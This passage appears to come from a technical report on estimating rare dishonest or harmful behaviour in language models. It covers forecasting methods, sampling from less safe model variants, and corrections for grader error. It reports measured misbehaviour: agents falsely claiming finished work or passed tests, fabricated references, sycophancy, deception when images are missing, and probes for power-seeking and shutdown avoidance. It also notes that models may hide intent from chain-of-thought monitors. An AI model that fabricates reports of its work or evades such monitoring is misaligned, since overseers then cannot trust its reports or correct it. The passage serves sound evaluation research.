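The distinction between rare requests and rare answers also depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. One question to Microsoft's Phi-4, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. For the most effective rephrasing, the chance was 19%. Taking the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of a typical change, but the result shows that a tiny probability for one wording is a poor guide to what happens when other people ask the same thing. These tests measured harmful compliance. Honesty may be less sensitive to wording, but finding out would require running the same test on it.

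### Forecasting the worst request

A developer may want to know whether any request after release will make the model misbehave reliably, having tested only a small fraction as many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the elicitation probabilities of the test requests. They convert each probability into a score:

*s* = −log(−log *q*)

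They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly with that score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts this for a broad family of distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the top 1% of test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. From the first threshold to the second, −log *q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the trend continues on a straight line, −log *q* falls by a third again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 requests should therefore have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. The developer can thus forecast a request that fails about 13% of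 the time without having seen one that fails more than about 1% of the time.

The method needs an elicitation probability for every test request, and the test requests must come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the main experiments, the requests asked Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which didn't require generating any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

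In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for everyday roles, such as assisting with sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

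Neither experiment measured honesty. A lie can take so many forms that an evaluator could rarely just calculate the probability of one sentence and would have to generate many answers to each request. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, again with dangerous substances. In three quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Ten points are also weak evidence for a straight line. If one request in 100,000 asks for a safety certificate, and the model always lies on such requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly contain none. The ten highest scores will then come from other kinds of request, and extending their trend will not reveal the lies on certificate requests.

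Angell and colleagues also tested an extreme-value forecast, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the rest. The predictions were close, but the rewordings came from only 309 original requests. A random split would put versions of nearly every original in both parts, so the result is better evidence about new wordings than about new kinds of request.

### Sampling from a less safe model

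Measuring a very small elicitation probability by repetition is expensive. Angell and colleagues make it cheaper with importance sampling, in which the evaluator generates answers from a different model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the less safe model does, each bad answer counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a case:

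estimated probability = sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the bad answers ÷ number of answers

Suppose the original model lies once in 10,000 answers to some request, and a less honest variant lies once in five. If every lie is 2,000 times as likely from the variant, each of the variant's lies counts as 1/2,000 of a lie by the original. A thousand answers from the variant will contain about 200 lies, which add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. A thousand answers from the original model would probably contain no lies.

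Angell and colleagues create the less safe model by steering. They compare the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activity as it writes. They can also blend the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words. Both methods keep the two models similar enough for the weights to stay moderate. On the harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with rates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

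The check is weakest when harmful answers are rare, which is when the method would be most useful. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 tries, the exact 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. An estimate that matches such a figure is therefore confirmed to little more than its rough size. The comparison also left out requests whose 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful ones.

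This is the only one of these methods whose published tests include behaviours close to dishonesty. Angell and colleagues estimated how often Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. A larger model scored the answers for the trait and for coherence. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait. The researchers chose leading questions because typical ones hardly ever produced either trait. The results therefore show that the method can measure such behaviour, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use or whether the models knew their claims were false.

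The less safe model must be capable of every failure that matters. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a failure to meet this requirement under-coverage. In the example above, suppose half of the original model's lies are of a kind that the variant tells only once in 10 million answers. A run of 1,000 answers will almost never include one, so the estimate will usually be half the true value, and the evaluator will have no warning. In about one in 10,000 runs, such a lie will appear with a weight of 500 and raise the estimate to roughly 50%. The estimate is therefore correct when averaged over all runs, although no single run comes close to the true value.

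Under-coverage is a particular concern for honesty. Developers often have versions of a model with less safety training, which comply with harmful requests more readily. But these versions may not fabricate test results more often, especially if the fabrication comes from training that rewards work that looks finished. An evaluator would first have to find or make a variant that lies more often in the relevant way.

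Long answers make the weights harder to control, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If the original model gave each of 1,000 words a probability 1% higher than the variant did, the answer would have a weight of about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They explain how to extend the formula to reasoning and longer conversations, but an agent's transcript would be very difficult for the method to handle. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

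Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the work of measuring prevalence if the evaluator treats every request separately. At 500 answers per request, covering 10,000 random requests would take five million answers, while a uniform sample of one million would be enough to measure an overall rate of one in 10,000 to within 10%. The method makes more sense for a short list of requests on which a single lie would be very harmful.

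### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe variant, but they blend it with the original in different proportions. Before choosing each word (or part of a word), a language model gives every candidate a score. Pernice and Aranguri combine the scores from the two models:

combined score = *α* × original model's score + (1 − *α*) × variant's score

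The blend is the original model at *α* = 1 and the variant at *α* = 0. They measure how often the blend misbehaves at values of *α* where misbehavior is common, and find that once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line as *α* rises. They extend this line to *α* = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if the blend misbehaves in 10% of runs at *α* = 0.6, in 1% at 0.7 and in 0.1% at 0.8, the original model should misbehave about once in 100,000 runs.

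The test used Alibaba's small Qwen 3 4B model and a variant that no longer refuses requests. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that the model had not complied with in 100 tries and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to sort the prompts equally accurately, and it did better than importance sampling. This reduction applies to sorting prompts into two groups, and the estimated rates are not necessarily as accurate as those from 30 times as many runs.

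The test did not cover honesty. Pernice and Aranguri argue that the method works for any behaviour with a pass-or-fail check, including failures over several turns, but they acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. A commenter on their post gives an example of how it could fail. The variant often insults users with one word, while the original model almost always uses a different word when it insults anyone. Adding more of the variant makes the first word more common but leaves the second unchanged, so the line predicts one insult in a million when the true rate is about one in 100,000. Similarly, a variant that invents references could lead an evaluator to underestimate dishonesty in a model that mostly invents test results.

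### Approaching a failure in steps

Some methods do not need a less safe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate answers only from the original model. At intervals, they use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers look most likely to end in the failure, and use more of the remaining samples to continue those. They weight the results to correct for this oversampling. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

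Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, adapt subset simulation, a technique that engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure will collapse. It replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones, each contained in the one before:

P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(failure, given the last step)

If each step has a probability of about 0.1, five steps reach a probability of one in 100,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating such a probability in steps takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for a uniform sample of similar accuracy. The steps are hard to define for a chatbot because there is no obvious measure of how close it is to a failure, whereas the load on a beam can show how close a bridge is to collapse.

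SCARCE embeds labelled examples of failures and normal cases, then scores each new case by its closeness to the failures. Each step uses a higher score than the last. The method assumes that failures occupy a distinct region of the embedding space and that a higher score means a greater chance of failure.

For language models, Wang and colleagues add a correction, because a high score is not the same as a failure:

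P(failure) = P(high score) × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. The correction has the same weakness as the filter in the stratified example. If most of the evaluator's labelled failures were easy to find, the evaluator will overestimate recall and underestimate the failure rate.

The tests covered misread images of handwritten digits and attempts to get past a model's refusals. On the refusal task, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average when at least one user in 1,000 was adversarial. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the result does not show that SCARCE is accurate to within 2.6%. The researchers also chose the share of adversarial users, so the estimates are not rates for real use.

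SCARCE has not been tried on honesty, and quiet fabrications would be a hard case for it. An agent's report that "all 225 tests passed" has the same wording whether or not the agent ran the tests, so an embedding of the report alone would be the same for the true and false versions. The score would also have to use the tool records.

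## Grading the sample and correcting for grader error

A measured rate of dishonesty depends on both how the evaluator sampled the replies and how accurately the grader labels them. When dishonesty is rare, a grader that is right 99% of the time can report almost five times the true rate.

### Why quiet fabrications are hard to grade

An undisclosed fabrication, such as an invented reference with a plausible title and the right format, looks like a good answer. Confident wording can also mislead a grader, as Advani found with false claims of success.

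The grader needs evidence from outside the reply, such as a library catalogue, the tool records or the chain of thought. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, a coding agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. A grader could not have detected this from the report alone, but could have seen it by reading the code.

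Sometimes the evidence is spread over a conversation. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's built-in grader was moderately good at catching invented statistics, which are visible in a single reply. It was worse at catching phantom items in a customer's cart, because that requires comparing several turns.

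People with access to the relevant records are usually the best graders available, but they are slow and make mistakes too. The corrections below treat their verdicts as correct, so they can't account for any fabrications these graders miss.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sensitivity is the share of dishonest replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of honest replies that it correctly passes. The grader's flags include both real cases and false alarms:

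observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models that grade other models.

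Suppose 250 of every 100,000 replies contain a fabrication, and the grader catches 80% of them. The table shows what it reports at three levels of specificity.

| Specificity | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 200 | 10 | 210 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% |
| 99% | 200 | 998 | 1,198 | 17% |

At 99.9% specificity, the reported rate is close to the true rate, and two in three flags are correct. At 99%, the reported rate is almost five times the true rate, and only one in six flags is correct. The formula recovers the true rate in every row. In the middle row, for example, (0.0029975 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0025.

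False alarms matter so much because there are 399 honest replies for every dishonest one. A grader that misses a fifth of the fabrications lowers the reported rate by a fifth at most, but false alarms can multiply it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which uses a language model to make daily estimates of the share of views that goes to rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes the grader to raise as few false alarms as possible while keeping its sensitivity above a minimum.

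Models that check references can fall far short of this standard. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of references were fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, so a flag would double the chance that a reference was fabricated. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabricated references, but they flagged so many real ones that fewer than 3% of their flags would be right. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each fabrication it caught.

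One remedy is to flag a reply only when several graders agree. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes panels at the education company MagicSchool that pass a reply if any grader passes it. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both to flag a reply would raise specificity to 99.99% but lower sensitivity to 64%. In practice, the same confident wording may mislead both graders, so the evaluator has to measure the whole panel's error rates.

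### Measuring the grader's error rates

A small error in the assumed specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. In the example, an error of 0.1 percentage points moves the corrected rate by about 125 per 100,000, half of the true rate. An error in the assumed sensitivity has a smaller effect. If the evaluator assumes a sensitivity of 80% when it is actually 70%, the corrected rate is 219 per 100,000 instead of 250.

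By the rule of three, a grader has to pass about 3,000 honest replies without a false alarm before the evaluator can be 95% confident that the grader's specificity is at least 99.9%. If the grader flags 300 replies per 100,000 and its specificity is somewhere between 99.9% and 100%, the true rate could still be anywhere from 250 to 375 per 100,000. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 10% of its value would take about 100,000 honest replies.

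Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate unless the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it, or the grader's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. Under this rule, an evaluator who observes 300 flags per 100,000 could skip the correction only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.03%. To confirm that, the evaluator would have to grade about 10,000 honest replies without a false alarm.

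It is often cheaper to have people check the flagged replies. The evaluator can then use

true rate = observed rate × share of flags that are real ÷ sensitivity

which does not require the specificity. Checking 300 flags would measure the share that are real with a standard error of about three percentage points.

But the evaluator still needs to know the grader's sensitivity, and checking flagged replies doesn't show how many fabrications the grader missed. In the example with 99.9% specificity, the 99,700 unflagged replies contain 50 fabrications, or about one in 2,000. People who read 2,000 unflagged replies would expect to find about one. If they found none, they still couldn't rule out up to 150 fabrications among the unflagged replies, three times the true number.

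Known fabrications are probably easier to spot than the rest, so testing a grader on a collection of them can make it look more accurate than it is. A grader that catches 95% of them might catch only half of the others. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring their grader's errors on part of the same random sample that they use to measure prevalence.

Low sensitivity also increases the number of transcripts the evaluator needs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) assumes that people remove the false alarms, and calculates that estimating how common a flaw is takes 147 transcripts with a grader of 95% sensitivity and 292 with one of 50% sensitivity, for the same precision. These sample sizes suit common flaws, but at a rate of 250 cases per 100,000, a sample of 200 replies would probably contain none.

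The correction fails if the grader flags nothing. If false alarms are impossible, an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero at any sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues found 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations that had all passed the coffee agent's quality check. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes. People found the problem only because they also read conversations that had passed.

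The formula can give a negative rate. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99.9%, an observed rate of 80 per 100,000 becomes −25 per 100,000. This suggests that the grader is more specific than the evaluator thought, or that chance affected one of the samples. Replacing the negative rate with zero makes the result look more sensible but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

### Prediction-powered inference

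Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take another approach, which doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator runs the grader on a large sample and has people label a smaller random sample that the grader has also labelled. The smaller sample shows how far the grader's rate is from the human one, and the evaluator subtracts the difference:

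estimated rate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate on the small sample)

Suppose the grader flags 300 of every 100,000 replies in the large sample. In a separate random sample of 10,000 replies, it flags 30, while people find 25 fabrications. The grader's rate is too high by 5 in 10,000, or 50 in 100,000, so the corrected estimate is 250 per 100,000. This correction includes fabrications the grader missed, because people also label the replies it didn't flag.

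Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller random error than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both samples come from the same population. But if the grader is poor, its labels can add more noise than information. To address this, *PPI++* (2023) weights the grader's labels according to how well they predict the human ones. At a weight of zero, the method uses only the human labels.

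The table applies the published formulas to the example with 250 fabrications per 100,000 replies and a sensitivity of 80%. It assumes 10,000 human labels on randomly chosen replies, and enough replies labelled only by the grader to make their sampling error negligible.

| Method | Standard error per 100,000, specificity 99.9% | Standard error per 100,000, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50 | 50 |
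| Rogan–Gladen | 47 | 128 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 39 | 102 |
| PPI++ | 34 | 47 |

With the more specific grader, PPI++ makes 10,000 human labels about as informative as 21,000. With the less specific grader, PPI++ barely improves on human labels alone, and the error more than doubles under the two methods that don't use a weight. A grader with 99% specificity therefore saves almost no human labelling when the behaviour is this rare, although it may still help find examples.

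All of these methods can give misleading results when the human sample is small. If people check 1,000 replies, there is a 61% chance that they will find none of the fabrications the grader missed. With no observed misses to correct for, the estimate tends to be too low and its interval too narrow. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a related adaptive method, reports "severe undercoverage" on one dataset, meaning that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. It presents this as a sign of how hard it is to estimate rare events with few labels.

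To make better use of a small human sample, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the replies into groups. A version that grouped replies by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but better statistics can't make up for a lack of dishonest replies in the human sample.

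### Human labels from a different mix of replies

Prediction-powered inference gives badly wrong estimates if the human-labelled replies come from a different mix than the ordinary replies and the evaluator ignores the difference. Suppose someone saves effort by building a labelled set in which half of the replies are fabrications. The grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 40% of that set, while people would label 50% as fabrications. The method would add this ten-point difference to the grader's rate on ordinary replies, giving an estimate that about 10% of them contain a fabrication, when the true rate is 0.25%.

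Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in this situation if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. That condition is hard to meet if the fabrications in the special set are unusually obvious. An evaluator who knows how likely each reply was to enter the labelled set can also reweight the labels to match ordinary traffic and then use prediction-powered inference.

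Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In their simulations, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval that treated the grader's labels as correct almost never did. The lowest nonzero true rate they simulated was 5%, so these results are weak evidence about behaviour that occurs in 0.25% of replies.

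Using a grader is not always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on the same number of human labels alone.

### Comparing two models with one grader

Correcting two models' results with grader error rates measured on only one of them can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A fabricates in 250 of every 100,000 replies and model B in 200. The grader catches 80% of the fabrications by either model, but its specificity is 99.9% on A's replies and 99.8% on B's, perhaps because B gives longer answers with more details to question. If the evaluator uses A's error rates for both, the corrected rates per 100,000 replies are 250 for A and 325 for B, which makes B appear 30% worse even though it fabricates less often.

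Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions. On the biology questions, using the same grader error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that favored the wrong model. One of the graders was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma.

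Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. This would expose a large mismatch, but J summarises a grader poorly when the behaviour is rare. In the fabrication example, when specificity drops from 99.9% to 99%, J falls only from 0.799 to 0.790, but the share of flags that are real falls from two thirds to one sixth. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is better.

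A grader may also favour models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this risk in a comparison of 15 models from four companies, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether replies to WildChat prompts were misaligned. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking. The result therefore does not depend on one particular grader, but both graders come from OpenAI and could share a bias towards its models.

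### What FaithDetector's score means at lower rates

FaithDetector, the automatic checker that Yang and colleagues built, is the best-documented grader for agents' work reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each one with the tool records and look for the kinds of overstatement found in earlier cases. The researchers compared FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra given the plain request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

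| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (sensitivity) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims passed (specificity) | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49) is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of its apparent errors result from a different standard of proof from the researchers'. For example, the researchers accepted a claim that an installation command created a file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

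The F1 scores apply only to samples with a similar share of unfaithful claims. Unfaithful claims appeared in 37% of reports, but Yang and colleagues scored FaithDetector on individual claims. The published precision, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 20% of those claims were unfaithful. This is more than the one in seven suggested by the counts per report, so some reports must have contained many more than three unfaithful claims. The next table holds FaithDetector's sensitivity and specificity constant and varies only the share of unfaithful claims.

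| | About 20% of claims unfaithful | 0.3% of claims unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | About 20% | 2.5% |
| Flags that are right | 91% | 10% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 89% | 19% |
| Macro-F1 | 93% | 59% |

On the original sample, FaithDetector's missed claims and false alarms nearly cancel, so the uncorrected rate is about right. If the true rate were 0.3%, the uncorrected rate would be eight times too high. FaithDetector is therefore useful for checking coding agents whose reports often overstate their work, but its macro-F1 score does not show that it can reliably measure rare dishonesty in chat.

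Errors also accumulate when an evaluator counts whole reports instead of individual claims. The test averaged about six claims per report. If false alarms are independent, a completely faithful report with six claims has a 13% chance of receiving at least one flag. To find the share of unfaithful reports, an evaluator has to measure the grader's errors on whole reports or have people check each flag.

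### Grading without the chain of thought

A grader that cannot see the chain of thought cannot apply definitions that depend on the model's reasoning, such as the one Williams and colleagues use for fabricated facts. At best, it can look for false statements, and so would also count honest mistakes.

Hiding the chain of thought had only a modest average effect on OpenAI's WildChat forecasts. Across the categories of misaligned behaviour, most of which concern honesty, the average error factor rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll included more models and found an increase from 3.6 to 4.0. The error factor rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a guess stated as a fact can look exactly like a fact the model had good reason to state.

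These averages are weak evidence that outsiders don't need the chain of thought. They measure how far a forecast is from OpenAI's measured rate, and much of that distance comes from using old conversations. If a forecast is too high for other reasons, a grader that misses more cases can bring it closer to the measured rate. The averages therefore don't measure how much sensitivity or specificity the grader lost.

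Access to the model's reasoning may also become less useful. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. The grader's sensitivity would then fall even if nobody changed the grader. Suppose it falls from 80% to 40% for a new model that fabricates as often as the old one. At 99.9% specificity, the number of flags falls from 300 to 200 per 100,000 replies. An evaluator who corrects for grader error using the old sensitivity estimates 125 fabrications per 100,000 and wrongly concludes that the new model fabricates half as often. To avoid this error, evaluators have to measure sensitivity again for each new model, including on replies whose reasoning raises no suspicion.

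### Why published rates differ more than a hundredfold

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37.24% of coding reports, while Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in 0.26% of ChatGPT replies. The first rate is about 143 times the second, although both seem to measure how often a model makes false claims about its work.

| | Coding reports | ChatGPT replies |
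|---|---|---|
| Unit | One report, usually containing several claims | One reply, which may not describe any work |
| Setting | Public coding sessions with several agents | Chats with GPT-5.4, excluding Codex and attached files |
| Definition | Any claim about the work that the records contradict or do not support | Claiming to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so |
| Grader | One person, with a second verifying the labels | GPT-5 with fixed instructions and access to the chain of thought |

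Other results give a rough idea of how much these differences can matter. Counting claims instead of reports lowers the coding rate from 37% to about 20%. In Transluce's study of coding sessions, counting only severe overselling lowered the rate by a factor of 19, and the rate was six times lower in Transluce's own sessions than in public ones. These effects overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied, but differences this large could produce a 144-fold gap even if both published rates were accurate.

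Grader error alone could not explain the gap. If the ChatGPT grader had caught only one case in ten and raised no false alarms, the true rate would still be only 2.6%. But grader error could greatly distort the ChatGPT rate. A specificity of 99.74% would produce about 260 flags per 100,000 even if GPT-5.4 had never misrepresented its work. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders but that the graders may be imperfect. The published rates are not corrected for grader error.

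Anyone who publishes a rate of dishonesty should therefore state:

- the behaviour counted, and whether it requires evidence that the model knew its claim was false
- the unit, such as a claim, a reply, a work report or a session, and which of these are in the denominator
- the model, product, users and dates, and any conversations left out
- how the evaluator drew the sample, how many items it contained and how many the grader flagged
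- who or what did the grading, with what instructions, and whether the grader could see the tool records and the chain of thought
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity for that model, and how many human-labelled replies of each kind these figures rest on
- how many unflagged replies people checked, and what they found
- whether the rate is corrected, by which method, and an interval that includes both sampling error and grader error

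## Comparing what the two kinds of evidence find

Most published rates of dishonesty differ in too many ways to be compared, but a few studies have tested the same models with both ordinary requests and adversarial prompts. Some of these studies follow successive versions of one company's model, and others rank models from several companies. Their results conflict.

### Replays against Challenging Prompts

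Williams and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They compared two ways of predicting how a new model would behave after release: replaying ordinary conversations, and using the model's results on Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI builds around earlier models' failures.

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of harmful reply will become more or less common with a new model. For example, if the new model fails more of the Challenging Prompts about hate than its predecessor did, hateful replies should become more common in use. The researchers predicted the direction of change for nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts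 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

The replay's lead on large changes comes from five cases that only it predicted correctly, three about extremism and two about violent wrongdoing. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts could only predict a tie, which the researchers counted as a miss. That is fair, because a test that every model passes cannot predict a change. But without extremism, the replay would be right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Extremist replies were also so rare that chance may explain some of the changes. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, they fell from about four to about two.

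The researchers also compared forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4. A failure rate on Challenging Prompts is not a forecast of the rate in use, so they converted one into the other with a separate formula for each category:

log(rate in use) = *α* × log(failure rate on the test) + *β*

The values of *α* and *β* come from fitting the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns. The table gives the results in cases per 100,000 replies.

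| Category | GPT-5.4, measured | Replay forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
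| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The replay was closer in six of the nine categories, including all four in which the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A test built from known failures can mislead, as it did for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of those prompts and GPT-5.4 failed none, so the formula predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear. In use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4.

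Williams and colleagues tested the overall difference with the same sign-flip test they had used to compare the replay with an assumption of no change. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favoured the replay at least as much as the real result did, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the result is not confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the measured rates.

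Their blind analysis had given *p* = 0.006, with the replay ahead in eight categories, but it compared the replay with faulty forecasts. The corrected analysis was fairer but no longer blind. The correction weakened the case for their own method, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to get a favourable result. Still, if two more of the 512 combinations had favoured the replay as strongly as the observed result did, *p* would have been above 0.05.

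All of these results concern harmful content. OpenAI had no Challenging Prompts for fabricated facts, lying about tools or any other honesty category, and its GPT-5.4 card gives deception rates only for representative prompts. The claim that replays would also predict dishonesty better than adversarial tests do is therefore an inference. It is reasonable with regard to selection, because a collection of old lies will miss new kinds of lies, just as a collection of old harassment misses new kinds of harassment. But replays have their own problems predicting dishonesty, as the large error on calculator hacking showed.

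### Honesty results for GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, contains both kinds of evidence about honesty itself, but for only one pair of models. For the ordinary requests, OpenAI gave some users the new model before its general release and ran automated monitors on its chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of cases that OpenAI counted as deceptive.

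| Requests | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Requests like those that had led to deception before | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Questions about a missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1 | 54 |
| Questions that need browsing, with a browser that always fails | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6 | 25.6 |

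In ordinary traffic, GPT-5.2 was deceptive about a fifth as often as GPT-5.1, though someone who saw only the last four rows would conclude that it was the less honest model.

Both findings can be correct because the test situations are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 1,000 refers to an image that never arrived. A rise in deception from 34.3% to 88.8% on those requests would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, which fell by 6.1 points. But a user whose upload had failed would be far more likely to get an invented answer.

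The missing-image test therefore revealed a failure that the traffic figure did not show. Replays could easily miss it too, since Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files. OpenAI found that part of the increase came from prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the image is missing. But the rate also rose when the format was flexible.

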